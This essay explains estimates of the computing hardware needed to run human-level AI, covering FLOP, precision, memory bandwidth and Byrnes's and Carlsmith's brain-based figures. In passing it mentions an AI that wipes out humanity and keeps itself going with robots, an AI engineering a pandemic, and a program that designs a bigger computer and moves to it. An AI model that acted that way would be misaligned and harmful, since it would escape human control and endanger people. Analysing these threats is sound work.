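# How much computing hardware human-level AI needs, and how the answer depends on software

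## The question, the units and the layers of software

How much computing hardware does it take to run an AI system that can do what a human can, at human speed? The roboticist Hans Moravec in 1998 and the inventor Ray Kurzweil in 2005 based forecasts of human-level AI largely on when computers would match the brain. Both knew the objection that hardware does nothing without software, and that the right software might be very hard to write. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, returned to the question for Open Philanthropy, a funder that wanted to know when AI would be able to do people's work. Published answers now range from one gaming PC to more than a million data-centre chips. Most of that spread comes from different assumptions about software, which affects how much hardware a task needs.

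Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, gave four reasons for wanting to know how much hardware human-level AI needs (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a common name for it). First, governments can plausibly monitor buildings full of specialised chips, but much less plausibly gaming PCs. Second, the hardware requirement affects whether an AI that wiped out humanity could keep itself going, with robots that salvage parts and build more robots. It could not if steering each robot took 10,000 high-end chips. Third, some people argue that human-level AI will never arrive, or never matter, because it would need impossibly large amounts of computing and electricity, and a low hardware requirement would refute that argument. Fourth, a new algorithm could run almost at once on all the chips already in the world, so some people think it safer to find the algorithm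 early, while the stock of chips is small. Byrnes suspects that one gaming PC is enough and thinks it is too late for that. He also answered the objection that only relative size matters because a bigger AI will always beat a smaller one. He replied that whether an AI can engineer a pandemic depends on its absolute ability, and that nobody can count on the owners of the bigger AI to prevent it.

### Units

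A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. FLOP measures an amount of work, as kilometres measure distance, and FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures speed. Large figures are written in the form 8.3e13, which means 8.3 × 10¹³, or 83 trillion. Dividing the work by the time allowed gives the speed required. If a task takes 1e18 FLOP and a person needs 1,000 seconds for it, an AI needs 1e15 FLOP/s to work at human speed. A machine with a tenth of that speed could still do the task, but would take 10,000 seconds.

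The precision of a number is how many bits it takes up, commonly 32, 16, 8 or 4. Using fewer bits makes numbers coarser but lets the same chip do far more operations per second. NVIDIA rates its current data-centre chip, the Rubin GPU, at 1.3e14 FLOP/s with ordinary 32-bit numbers, 4e15 with 16-bit numbers and 1.75e16 with 8-bit numbers. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, does many simple operations in parallel.) Part of the gain comes from special circuits that only multiply matrices, which is most of the computation neural networks need. A speed quoted without its precision can therefore mislead by a factor of a hundred.

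A chip's performance depends on its memory as well as the speed of its arithmetic. Memory capacity is the number of bytes the chip can hold, a byte being eight bits, and memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second it can fetch from that memory. Arithmetic circuits sit idle when data do not reach them in time, and Carlsmith reports that arithmetic is often not the bottleneck in AI and brain modelling. One of his examples is a brain simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who did not have the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the strengths of all the simulated connections. His program instead regenerated the anatomy of the whole brain at every time step, which took more arithmetic but less memory.

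Nearly all current AI runs on neural networks, programs that turn an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers they multiply by, called parameters, come from training on data. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, pieces of about three quarters of an English word. Processing one token takes about 2 FLOP (a multiplication and an addition) for each active parameter, meaning each parameter the model uses for that token.

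An example shows how these quantities interact. A model with 10 billion parameters, all of them active and stored at 16 bits (2 bytes) each, takes up 20 GB, so it fits on a gaming GPU with 24 GB of memory. Generating one token takes 2e10 FLOP, and the GPU performs about 1.65e14 16-bit operations per second, enough for about 8,000 tokens per second. But the GPU must also read all 20 GB from memory for each new token, and at 1e12 bytes per second it can do so only 50 times a second. When the model writes a single text, it therefore generates at most 50 tokens per second, and the arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99% of the time.

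Training sets a model's parameters by running the model repeatedly and adjusting them along the way. AlphaGo Zero, a system that DeepMind built to play the board game Go, trained on about 5 million games against itself. The image classifier ResNet-152 needs about 1e10 FLOP to label one picture and took about 1e19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much, according to figures from Hernandez and Amodei that Carlsmith cites. The opening question concerns only the hardware needed to run a human-level AI, and a computer that could run one may be far too small to train it.

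### What "human-level" can mean

Carlsmith's target is any cognitive task the human brain can perform, where a task means turning given inputs into outputs of a specified kind. His examples have deadlines, which make it possible to state the requirement in FLOP/s: writing working code from a description of a complex software problem within an hour, reviewing a *Nature* submission within a week as well as an average reviewer would, and earning a perfect score on new problems from the Putnam mathematics competition within six hours.

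Byrnes uses a narrower and higher standard, an AI that can invent new science and technology as well as John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped found game theory and computer science. He estimates the hardware such an AI would need about three years after the method for building it becomes widely known, when programmers have had time to make it efficient.

A much lower bar is the set of tasks that current models already complete. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks chips, data centres and models, used this bar in October 2025 to estimate how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run on its hardware. It estimated about 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million, covering only the work that GPT-5, OpenAI's model at the time, could do. This bar also moves, since the set of tasks grows with each new model.

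Estimates for different targets are not directly comparable. Epoch AI illustrated this with OpenAI's hardware, which it estimated could supply roughly 1e25 FLOP per day for running models. If each worker requires 1e15 FLOP/s around the clock, a common estimate for the brain, that is enough for about 100,000 workers. Counting the tokens that GPT-5 spends on tasks within its reach instead gives 7 million workers, some seventy times more. The brain estimate is meant to cover everything a person can do, while the token count covers only those tasks.

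An easier target does not necessarily need less hardware. When Byrnes wrote, 108 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had a median forecast of 3e17 FLOP/s for an AI at parity with humans, five years after the first such AI is demonstrated. Byrnes thought this was more than 3,000 times too high, although his own target was much harder than theirs. He tentatively suggested that a huge language model might pass the Metaculus test by brute force, whereas science at von Neumann's level would require new ideas, and the resulting algorithm could need much less computing power to run.

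### Enough, minimum and equivalent

Even with the target fixed, "how much hardware" can mean several things. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith 2020), a summary of the longer work, separates them with an analogy. Suppose you want to build a brick bridge across a river that already has a bridge, and you wonder whether you have enough bricks. If the existing bridge is made of 100,000 bricks, you know that 100,000 is enough. The minimum may be much lower, because you can't tell from one bridge how efficient bridges can get. If the existing bridge is steel, you could still work out how many bricks would do the same job, but the question of how many bricks it is "equivalent" to has no clear answer until you say what you want to know.

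Studying the brain can yield a budget of FLOP/s that is big enough to do the tasks the brain does, and Carlsmith claims no more than this for his central figure of 1e15. He sorts the possible meanings of the FLOP/s "equivalent" to the brain into four groups and finds problems with all of them. He also acknowledges that it is generally easier to show that some amount is enough than to show that nothing smaller would do. A later method that did the same tasks with a hundredth of the hardware would not refute an earlier estimate of what is sufficient.

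His figures hold only if someone has the right software and the machine has enough memory and bandwidth to keep its arithmetic circuits busy. You can't tell from a FLOP/s figure which computers would be sufficient without also checking their memory and bandwidth.

### The layers of software

"Software" here includes the trained model as well as the code around it. Carlsmith quotes Dongarra and colleagues, who wrote in 2003 that a computer's performance depends on, among other things, the algorithm, the programming language, the implementation and the human effort behind it. For AI systems, it helps to split software into layers.

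- **Algorithm and architecture.** The algorithm is the method of computation. The architecture is the structure of the model: its parts, how they connect and which of them run at each step. Together they determine how many operations a task takes and how much data has to move.
- **Kernels and compilers.** A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a particular chip. A compiler translates general code into instructions for the chip and can generate kernels automatically.
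- **Framework.** Researchers write, train and run models in a framework such as PyTorch or JAX, which turns their description of a model into a series of kernel calls.
- **The system that runs the job.** A large model does not fit on one chip. Further software splits it across many machines, moves data between them and restarts the work when a machine fails.

The layers enter the hardware estimate at different places:

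chips needed = FLOP/s the algorithm requires ÷ (peak FLOP/s of one chip × utilization)

Utilization is the share of the chip's peak speed that goes into arithmetic the model requires. Suppose an algorithm requires 1e15 FLOP/s and runs at 16-bit precision on Rubin GPUs, each of which peaks at 4e15 FLOP/s. At full utilization, a quarter of one chip would be enough. At the 5% to 30% utilization that Epoch AI assumed in its estimate for OpenAI, the algorithm would need roughly one to five chips.

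Kernels, frameworks and job systems mostly affect utilization, which cannot exceed 100%. If utilization starts at 5% to 30%, perfect code at those layers would reduce the hardware needed by a factor of 3 to 20. That could save a company with a data centre a lot of money, but it is small compared with the spread in published estimates. The savings from better algorithms have no known limit, because nobody knows the minimum arithmetic that human-level performance requires. The lower layers may also influence which algorithms get developed. Researchers tend to try what their framework makes easy, and an algorithm that needs little arithmetic but runs poorly on existing kernels may look slow in a first test and be abandoned.

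### Three machines

A gaming GPU, a data-centre chip and a whole data centre roughly span the range of the published answers.

| Hardware | 32-bit FLOP/s | 16-bit FLOP/s | 8-bit operations/s | Memory | Bandwidth (bytes/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090, gaming GPU (2022) | 8.3e13 | 1.65e14 | 6.6e14 | 24 GB | 1.0e12 |
| Rubin GPU, data-centre chip (2026) | 1.3e14 | 4e15 | 1.75e16 | 288 GB | 1.9e13 |
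| Colossus 2, data centre (November 2026) | – | – | 2.9e21 | – | – |

Byrnes based his estimate on NVIDIA's RTX 4090, at 8.3e13 FLOP/s and 1e12 bytes per second. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Reveals Ada Lovelace GPU Secrets* gives the same numbers and a launch price of $1,599. The 8.3e13 is the card's 32-bit speed, the lowest of several published for it. *RTX 4090*, a specification sheet from the GPU rental company Vast.ai, lists speeds up to 1.3e15 operations per second at 8 bits, 16 times the 32-bit speed, but that figure assumes that the chip can skip half of the multiplications because one of the numbers in each is zero. Without that assumption, the 8-bit speed is 6.6e14, as in the table.

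Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, belongs to SpaceXAI and was the largest AI data centre by computing capacity in late November 2026. Epoch AI put it at 1.475 million H100-equivalents, drawing 1,246 megawatts. The H100 is an older NVIDIA data-centre chip, and Epoch AI counts one H100-equivalent as 1.979e15 8-bit operations per second, so the site's total is the 2.9e21 operations per second in the table. The site has fewer physical chips than H100-equivalents because it uses newer models. In August, when the estimate stood at 1.11 million H100-equivalents, the company disclosures used in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* added up to about 440,000 processors.

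At 8-bit precision, Colossus 2 matches about 170,000 Rubin GPUs or 4.4 million RTX 4090s. Dividing by the RTX 4090's 32-bit speed instead would give 35 million cards, eight times too many. SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding-software company Cursor all use the site, so the total does not describe a single computer. Epoch AI also warns that a data centre may not work as one training cluster even if all its servers are on one network.

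## How much cheaper than the brain a better algorithm could be

Estimates based on the brain count events in its cells. Carlsmith multiplied the number of synapses, the connections between neurons, by how often a spike (a neuron's brief electrical pulse) passes through each one and by the FLOP needed to reproduce its effect. A computer that fast could imitate the brain's parts, but it may not need to. If the parts together carry out an algorithm, a programmer who understood it could write it directly for a chip and avoid the computation needed to imitate cells.

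### Simulating the parts or running the algorithm

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes compares two ways to multiply two numbers on a laptop. The processor can multiply them directly, in a few clock cycles, or it can simulate, transistor by transistor, a pocket calculator chip multiplying them. The simulation takes orders of magnitude longer to give the same answer because it has to track how thousands of transistors, wires and capacitors affect one another over time.

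In December 2025 he added an example with real numbers, from a 2011 Ars Technica article about emulators, programs that let one machine run another's software. The Super Nintendo, a game console from 1990, generally ran at 3 MHz. A programmer trying to reproduce it exactly struggled to get his emulator to run at full speed on a 3 GHz PC, whose clock was a thousand times faster. Yet in the 1990s, people played the same games on 25 MHz PCs with less faithful emulators. Those emulators generally needed patches for particular games, and the picture did not always match the original pixel for pixel, but they were obviously running the same games. The most detailed emulator in the article, DICE, simulates every transistor of very old games. In 2011 even the fastest computer available was too slow to run Pong, from 1972, on it in real time.

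Exact emulation of the console therefore took about 120 times the clock speed of approximate emulation. It is harder to say how rough a copy of the brain could be and still think, because nobody yet knows which details of a neuron matter. Emulator writers could play a game and see what had gone wrong.

### From spikes to 1e14 FLOP/s

Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's estimate of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s, which is based on counting spikes through synapses, and revises it one step at a time.

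| Step | Carlsmith | Byrnes | What the change rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of synapses | 1e14 to 1e15 | 1e14 | Evidence: he traces the higher figure to an unexplained number in a talk and to a calculation that gave all neurons as many synapses as the large cells of the cortex |
| Spikes per synapse per second | 0.1 to 1 | 0.1 to 1, probably near 0.1 | His reading of the evidence |
| FLOP per spike through a synapse | 1 to 100 | 1 | Partial evidence: one model of what a cortical neuron computes |
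| Saving from running the algorithm directly | none | a factor of perhaps 100 | Nothing: he says he states it without justification |
| Saving from leaving out irrelevant tasks and designing for science | none | about 2 for tasks such as smell, an uncertain amount for design | Judgement |

For the third step, Byrnes relies on a model of the main type of neuron in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. In a simplified version, synapses sit in clusters of ten along a neuron's branches, and a branch fires if all ten synapses in one cluster receive a spike at once. To work out whether a branch fires, a program needs only an AND within each cluster and an OR across clusters, which is far less work than a multiplication for every synapse. That would take much less than 1 FLOP per spike, but Byrnes strongly suspects that synapses do other things too, so he uses 1 FLOP per spike.

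Multiplying the synapse count, the spike rate and 1 FLOP per spike gives between 1e13 and 1e14 FLOP/s. Byrnes calls 1e14 a very conservative upper bound, and an RTX 4090 performs 8.3e13 FLOP/s. The bound does not depend on the unjustified factor of 100, which would lower the estimate to between 1e11 and 1e12 FLOP/s. That factor serves as a safety margin in case a spike takes more than 1 FLOP. If a spike took 100 FLOP, the total would rise to between 1e15 and 1e16 FLOP/s, and Byrnes would need the whole factor to bring it back to 1e14 or less.

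Some readers thought a synapse needs much more computation than Byrnes estimated. The researcher Davidad argued for about 1,000 FLOP per synapse per second, which over 1e14 synapses comes to 1e17 FLOP/s, or 1,200 RTX 4090s. A computer engineer who works on AI chips reached nearly the same figure. He assumed 68 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and a program that updates every connection 1,000 times a second, which gives 6.8e16 operations per second. His estimate is higher than Byrnes's mostly because of the update rate, since Byrnes counts a synapse only when a spike arrives, at most about once a second.

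Byrnes replied to the engineer that a chip doesn't need one virtual neuron for each real one. The cortex groups about 100 neurons into a unit called a minicolumn, and he guesses that a future programmer could write code that does what a minicolumn does without simulating its 100 neurons. The engineer himself expected people to find something much better than a minicolumn, just as aircraft designers managed without flapping wings. He thereby concedes much of Byrnes's point, though he doesn't estimate how much computing this would save.

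### What evolution left to save

Byrnes has limited sympathy for the view that AI will need far less computation than the brain. People who hold it argue that evolution is short-sighted and barely selected for skill at writing code or inventing technology, the tasks that matter most here. But when someone proposes a better design for intelligence, Byrnes usually thinks the brain already works that way or has a better way. He sees more room for savings in the change from cells to silicon. Signals travel extremely slowly along neurons, and he thinks the whole cerebellum, a large structure at the back of the brain, is a massive workaround for a delay that a chip would not have.

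Other people expect AI to remain much less efficient than the brain for a long time. They think evolution filled the brain with intricate machinery, as if it had trained a learning algorithm on millions of lifetimes of experience. Programmers who could not reproduce that machinery would have to make up for it with more computation. Byrnes mostly rejects this too. He thinks evolution fine-tuned things such as the network's layout and settings, which a small team could get right by trial and error. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) adds that the design has to fit in a rather small genome, and that the same brain, without modification, went on to invent farming, science and rocket ships.

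One reader replied that a small genome still has room for twenty separate innovations. Evolution searches in small steps, so each innovation probably had to be useful by itself, and each could be hard for researchers to find. Researchers who had found only some of them might build a human-level AI that needs an enormous amount of hardware to run. This seems right, but it applies more to the hardware needed for early versions than to the hardware needed once people have found the rest.

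Another argument against large savings is that living cells are already close to the thermodynamic limit of efficiency, as *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* claims. That limits how much energy could be saved on each operation, but the brain's algorithm could still use far more operations than the task requires. Byrnes also doubts that energy matters much. A brain uses about 20 watts, and a chip that used 1,000 times as much would cost about $2 an hour in electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

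### Byrnes's probabilities and doubts

In January 2023, Byrnes gave a 75% probability that one gaming PC with an RTX 4090 is enough to run human-level AI at human speed. He gave an 85% probability that one high-end gaming PC on sale in 2033 will be enough to run it at 20% of human speed or faster. Both figures assume three years have passed since the method for building such AI became widely known. He would shorten that period if the AIs helped much with the work, and lengthen it if only a few people knew the method.

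If a 2023 PC is enough, a 2033 one surely is, so the 85% includes the 75%. Ten years of better hardware and a fivefold cut in speed add only ten percentage points. Byrnes evidently thinks that if one RTX 4090 falls short, it probably falls short by a lot. He listed the likeliest reasons it might do so by a factor of 1,000 or more, roughly in order:

- Researchers miss a principle that saves the brain many orders of magnitude of computation. They make up for it with scale, and nobody finds it even a few years later.
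- Something is wrong that nobody has thought of, or that Byrnes in particular doesn't know about.
- His argument that the brain stores little information is confused, and AI needs 10 to 100 terabytes of memory, as the number of synapses would suggest.
- People settle on a needlessly complicated algorithm in which a tiny part does all the work. He gives this little weight, since he expects someone to isolate the useful part within three years.

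In June 2024 he corrected two mistakes in his memory argument and stood by both probabilities. He said these doubts were the main reason the probabilities were not higher.

### Human-level AI on a 286

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that superhuman AI would kill everyone, made a far more extreme claim to the researcher Richard Ngo. He said a superintelligence could probably run human-equivalent intelligence at human speed on a 286, an Intel processor from 1982, though perhaps with less fine motor control. He also would not be surprised if human programmers, after something like a hundred or a thousand years, got it running on a home computer from 1995. Byrnes knows of no written justification for either claim.

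One objection is that a 286 is too slow to process live video, which takes at least a few operations on every pixel of every frame. At 640 × 480 pixels and 30 frames a second, that is 9.2 million pixels per second, or 28 million operations at three per pixel. A 286 at 12 MHz takes at least two clock cycles for even a simple operation, so it can do at most 6 million per second, about a fifth of what the video needs. Byrnes finds the objection plausible, but it doesn't rule out an intelligent program with coarser vision or none. Blind people are intelligent, and video of 100 × 100 pixels at 10 frames a second would take only 300,000 operations per second, or 5% of the chip's capacity.

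Memory is harder to get around. A 286 can address 16 MB, while Byrnes estimated that an adult brain stores up to 10 GB, about 600 times as much, and later allowed for 100 GB. A program can sometimes recompute things instead of storing them, but he thinks a 286 is too slow to make up the difference that way. A program also must store facts it can't derive from first principles, such as what a word means or who lives next door. A disk would add storage, but access to it would be slow. Byrnes thinks 16 MB is too little, though he calls this a hunch. It applies about equally to home computers from 1995, which rarely had more memory.

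The limits are clearer on machines with much less memory. *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* uses the example of the Commodore 64, a home computer with 64 KB. A typical vocabulary of 20,000 words doesn't fit in that without compression, even without definitions. If a program represents each word's meaning with 100 one-byte numbers, 512 KB holds only about 5,000 words.

Another reader defended the small machines differently, arguing that a 286 or a 1995 PC could hold the genome of a simple bacterium and a model of every atom in its largest protein. A program running on one might therefore be able to design a more powerful computer and move to it. This claim is weaker than Yudkowsky's, because the program could take years over each step.

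### Chess programs and insect brains

*Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* also judges a Cray-1, a 1975 supercomputer with 8 MB of memory and 1.6e8 FLOP/s, to be reasonably safe. One reason it gives is that the Cray-1 is roughly comparable to a fruit fly's brain, which has about 100,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, and evolution has not produced general intelligence in a brain that size, though this may be because flies had no use for it.

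Chess suggests that a designer can get abilities from an insect-sized brain that evolution never did. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano remarked that a program needs only a brain "very much smaller than an insect brain" to play chess much better than a human, though people used to think chess drew on all of their intelligence. Christiano said that science clearly makes better use of the human brain than chess does, but that nobody knows how much better. He found it conceivable that a mind only as smart as a crow, but designed for science, would be far better at it than humans.

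Byrnes checked the comparison by size. He believes that a superhuman chess network in the style of DeepMind's AlphaZero has fewer than 50 million parameters. A honeybee has perhaps 1 million neurons and 1 billion synapses, which would be at least 20 synapses for each of the network's parameters.

Counting operations gives the opposite result. A network of this kind applies most of its parameters at each of the board's 64 squares, so it needs several billion FLOP to evaluate one position, and it evaluates many positions before each move. At Byrnes's rate of 1 FLOP per spike and at most one spike per synapse per second, the bee's brain uses no more than 1 billion FLOP per second. Other chess programs do far less arithmetic per position and still beat every human, so Christiano may be right even by this measure, but AlphaZero is a poor example. Chess also requires no knowledge of anything outside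 the board, so it is risky to assume that a better algorithm would reduce the computation needed for science by a similar amount.

### What forecasters expect

In *How many FLOPS for human-level AGI?* (2019), Anthony Aguirre asked Metaculus users how much computing power it takes to match human intelligence at a comparable speed. Byrnes reported in January 2023 that the median answer was 3e17 FLOP/s, which corresponds to about 3,600 RTX 4090s. The median was 1.1e17 FLOP/s in February 2025. By November 2025 it was 1.6e17 FLOP/s, or about 1,900 cards, based on 126 forecasters (Metaculus 2019, under the question's longer title, *What will the necessary computational power to replicate human mental capability turn out to be?*).

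Forecasters disagree enormously, which the median alone doesn't show. The combined forecast puts a quarter of the probability below 3.5e14 FLOP/s (about four RTX 4090s), including 7% below 1e12, and another quarter above 5.4e19 (about 650,000 RTX 4090s). The estimates may also be higher because the question counts a full brain emulation as human-level AI. Someone who expects emulation to come first should forecast the computing power needed to simulate the brain's parts, even if a better algorithm would need much less.

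Byrnes found only one specific argument for such high numbers in the comments, and it came from Aguirre himself. It is based on the Landauer limit, the least energy that physics allows for erasing one bit of information. Aguirre would be surprised if neurons did not compute within a couple of orders of magnitude of that limit. If they do, the energy in a single spike would be enough for millions of FLOP. Byrnes replied that much of that energy isn't used for computation. A cell that sends a spike along a nerve fibre uses energy in proportion to the fibre's length just to move one bit from one place to another.

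### The 2025 restatement and the replies

Byrnes repeated the claim in June 2025, in *Foom & Doom 1*. He guessed that running human-level AI at human speed will take something like one consumer gaming GPU, and he now said the same of training it. He expects this of a kind of AI that nobody has yet discovered, with a learning algorithm like the cortex's, and not of language models, however much they improve. The guess rests largely on his opinions about what the brain computes. He refers readers to his 2023 post for the argument, so the restatement adds little new evidence about the compute needed to run such an AI.

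One commenter questioned whether a far more efficient algorithm exists. Several newer architectures, including RWKV and Mamba, perform about as well as the transformer, the architecture behind most language models. The commenter took this to mean that these architectures share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. Another reader answered that the bottleneck might come from their shared general approach. If so, their similar results are weak evidence about the kind of algorithm Byrnes has in mind.

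Other replies accepted that human-level AI could eventually need very little computation, but expected the first versions to need much more. One commenter predicted that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU, someone will use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research. He gave a chance of about 3% that, before any larger group has built powerful AI, a small team with less computing power than 32 H100s will take a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks. Another commenter expected the first human-level systems to use a lot of computation even if 1e14 FLOP/s or less eventually turns out to be enough.

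These predictions are compatible with Byrnes's 75%, which applies only after three years of improvements, but they conflict with how he expects the method to arrive. In 2023 he argued that people run many more experiments on small clusters than on giant ones, so a startup or university group could well find the new algorithm first and bring it to human level on the machines it already has. He has since looked into how the algorithms behind language models improved, and said afterwards that he stood by the 2025 post.

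## Why memory and sparsity change the answer

Byrnes's 1e14 FLOP/s is about the peak speed of one RTX 4090, but a chip reaches its peak only while data arrive fast enough. People who roughly agree on the size of the brain have estimated that running it takes one such card, or 100 of them, or 960 data-centre chips, or 1.25 million. Their estimates differ mostly because they make different assumptions about memory.

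### Operations per byte

*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* quotes Jacob Cannell, who writes about the efficiency of brains and computers. According to Cannell, GPUs of about 2022 did up to 1e15 low-precision operations per second but fetched only about 1e12 bytes per second from memory. That is 1,000 operations per byte, so a program must use each fetched byte about 1,000 times to keep the arithmetic circuits busy. For much of the history of ordinary processors, the ratio was close to one. Engineers call the limit that memory speed puts on computation the von Neumann bottleneck, because it comes from keeping memory and arithmetic separate, as in the von Neumann computer design.

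A program has a ratio of its own, its arithmetic intensity, which is the number of operations it does for each byte it fetches. If this is lower than the chip's ratio, memory sets the speed:

achievable FLOP/s = the smaller of peak FLOP/s and (arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

On a graph, achievable speed rises in a straight line with intensity until it reaches the chip's peak, then stays flat. Engineers call this shape a roofline and its corner the knee. For the RTX 4090, the knee is at 83 operations per byte with 32-bit numbers, 165 with 16-bit numbers and 660 with 8-bit numbers. The Rubin GPU of 2026 has 19 times the RTX 4090's bandwidth, but its arithmetic speed has increased by an even larger factor, so its knee with 8-bit numbers is at about 920.

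Suppose a program fetches an 8-bit weight (a parameter that sets the strength of one connection), multiplies by it, adds the result to a total and moves on to the next weight. It does two operations for each byte it fetches. An RTX 4090 can fetch about 1e12 bytes per second from its memory, so it can do at most 2e12 operations per second this way, 0.3% of its 8-bit peak. At that rate, 1e14 operations per second would take 50 cards.

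The knee's position also depends on what software was popular when engineers designed the chip. *The Computer Architecture of AI (in 2024)* (2024) explains that designers fit a chip to the programs people will run on it, with a lag of about five years, and put the knee where it suits most users. When Google analysed this for its TPUv4 AI chip, the neural networks it cared about had an arithmetic intensity close to the knee of NVIDIA's A100, a data-centre chip from 2020. The later H100 has its knee in almost the same place. A new algorithm that did far fewer operations per byte would probably have to run for some years on chips designed for other software.

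*Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* points out that the brain seems to have no such imbalance. A synapse both stores information in its physical structure and does the calculation, so nothing has to travel between a memory and a processor. Cannell puts the brain's ratio near one.

### Four estimates for the same brain

The table separates two requirements that the original estimates often mix. The chips must hold all the data, and they must fetch it as often as the program needs. The A100s in the table each have 80 GB of memory and fetch 2e12 bytes per second.

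| Estimate | Data to hold | Times per second | Bytes per second | Chips to hold it | Chips to fetch it | Published figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | 10 GB | up to 100 | up to 1e12 | 1 RTX 4090 | 1 RTX 4090 | 1 RTX 4090 |
| Reader's reply to Byrnes | 1e14 synapses × 1 byte = 100 TB | 1 | 1e14 | 4,200 RTX 4090s | 100 RTX 4090s | 100 RTX 4090s |
| Computer engineer's comment | 6.8e13 connections × 1 byte = 68 TB | 1,000 | 6.8e16 | 850 A100s | 34,000 A100s | 960 A100s |
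| Earlier comment, from another discussion | 8.6e13 connections × 29 bytes = 2.5 PB | 1,000 | 2.5e18 | 31,000 A100s | 1.25 million A100s | 1.25 million A100s |

The reader who replied to Byrnes accepted his count of up to 1e14 spikes through synapses per second, but objected that a GPU reaches its advertised speed only when it multiplies one matrix by another, which lets it use each weight many times. A single brain supplies only one list of active neurons at a time, so the GPU uses each weight once and must move about a byte of data per operation. Each card can move 1e12 bytes per second, so moving 1e14 takes the 100 cards. But 100 cards hold only 2.4 TB in total. If each synapse takes a byte, storing the whole network would require about 4,200 cards, or 1,250 chips with 80 GB each. Cannell's own estimate for training human-level AI, about 1,000 GPUs, is close to the 1,250-chip figure and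 is also based on memory.

The engineer first calculated that his 6.8e16 operations per second would take 17 H100s at their advertised peak, which he raised to 48 because no program reaches the peak. Those 48 chips hold 3,840 GB, about 5% of the 68 TB of weights, so he multiplied by 20 and got 960. Dividing 68 TB by the 80 GB on each chip gives 850. But his figure accounts only for storing the weights, not for reading them. Together, 960 A100s can read 68 TB about 28 times a second, and he had assumed 1,000 updates a second. If every update reads every weight from memory, he needs 34,000 A100s.

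The 1.25 million figure follows from its assumptions, but the price attached to it is wrong. The comment gives $199,000 per A100, or $249 billion in all. But $199,000 was NVIDIA's launch price for the DGX A100, a complete system with eight of these chips. At eight chips per system, the total is $31 billion. The computer engineer's figure of about $25,000 per chip agrees with this.

If the same cards have to meet both requirements in each row, the four estimates are 1, 4,200, 68,000 and 2.5 million RTX 4090s.

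### Reading only the connections in use

The two largest estimates assume that the program reads every connection 1,000 times a second. The commenter with the 2.5 petabytes argued that the program must read even a silent neuron's weights to check whether it should fire. A simple program would do this, but a program can avoid it because a weight affects a neuron only when a spike arrives through that synapse. Between spikes, the program needs to update only a running total for each neuron. Updating 86 billion 4-byte totals 1,000 times a second takes 3.4e14 bytes per second, which 170 A100s can fetch. If a spike passes through each synapse once a second, the top of Carlsmith's range, reading the connections adds 2.5e15 bytes per second, or 1,250 A100s. The traffic then needs about 1,400 chips instead of 1.25 million, so the larger requirement is the 31,000 chips needed to hold the data.

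Learning could undo some of this saving. Davidad's estimate of 1,000 FLOP per synapse per second assumes about ten variables in each small compartment of a neuron, all changing about 100 times a second in ways that matter for learning and memory. If he is right, a program may have to keep reading and writing those variables even when no spikes arrive. He said his estimate would be a lot lower for a brain that ran without learning.

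The brain is sparse in its wiring as well as its activity, with no connection between most pairs of neurons. The reader who replied to Byrnes put the local sparsity of the cortex at tenfold or more. At tenfold sparsity, a program that stores the connections as a full grid, the layout GPUs handle best, would need 1e15 entries for 1e14 synapses, and nine in ten would be zeros. Updating the grid 100 times a second would take 1e17 FLOP/s, a thousand times Byrnes's figure, and nearly all of those operations would be multiplications by zero.

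The program could instead list only the connections that exist, storing a neuron's address and a weight for each. Telling 86 billion neurons apart takes 37 bits, or about 5 bytes, so an entry with a 1-byte weight takes 6 bytes, compared with 10 bytes per real connection in the grid. This saves some memory and nearly all the wasted arithmetic. But a GPU fetches memory in blocks and is slow at jumping between scattered addresses, and frameworks support sparse networks poorly. At 6 bytes per connection instead of the commenter's 29, the 2.5 petabytes would shrink to about 0.5. His 29 bytes also included variables for learning, though he got the number by dividing a magazine's figure for the whole brain by the number of connections.

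### How Byrnes arrives at 10 GB

Byrnes asks how much the brain knows and assumes that a good program would need to store only that, not the brain's connections.

He starts from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, whose 175 billion parameters take up 700 GB at 32 bits each. He guesses that compression could reduce this to 100 GB with little loss, and that GPT-3 stores 100 times as much knowledge as any person has about grammar, vocabulary, celebrity gossip, entomology and so on. One person's knowledge of this kind would then fit in about 1 GB. He judges from brain scans and studies of brain injuries that at least 10% of the cortex mainly stores such information. If the rest of the cortex stores information at the same density, the total is 10 GB. As a check, he notes that a person would accumulate 10 GB by permanently storing 100 bits every second for 25 years, which seems a little high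 to him.

No measurement supports the factor of 100, which is the weak step in the argument. One reader objected that the argument assumes its conclusion by taking for granted that a 2022 language model already has all the capacity needed for human-level language. Byrnes replied by asking what the hundreds of missing gigabytes would contain. He believes that the existing models that recognise speech, produce it, label images and control robots at least decently would each compress to less than 1 GB. That is a fair challenge, but performing decently is a lower standard than matching a human, and much lower than matching von Neumann.

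If Byrnes is right, the brain stores 100 billion bits across 100 trillion synapses, or 0.001 bits per synapse. He offers several explanations for why it has so many synapses. In the visual cortex, hundreds of thousands of small patches each process their own part of the field of view, and each has to learn separately how to detect an edge. A convolutional network, the usual kind of neural network for images, learns one edge detector and applies it everywhere. But the visual cortex is only 18% of the cortex, and Byrnes admits that he has no comparably neat explanation for most of the rest. He suggests more broadly that synapses calculate as well as store, so a fact used in 1,000 different calculations may need 1,000 synapses. Some synapses may also be innate scaffolding, which he thinks accounts for less than a factor of two.

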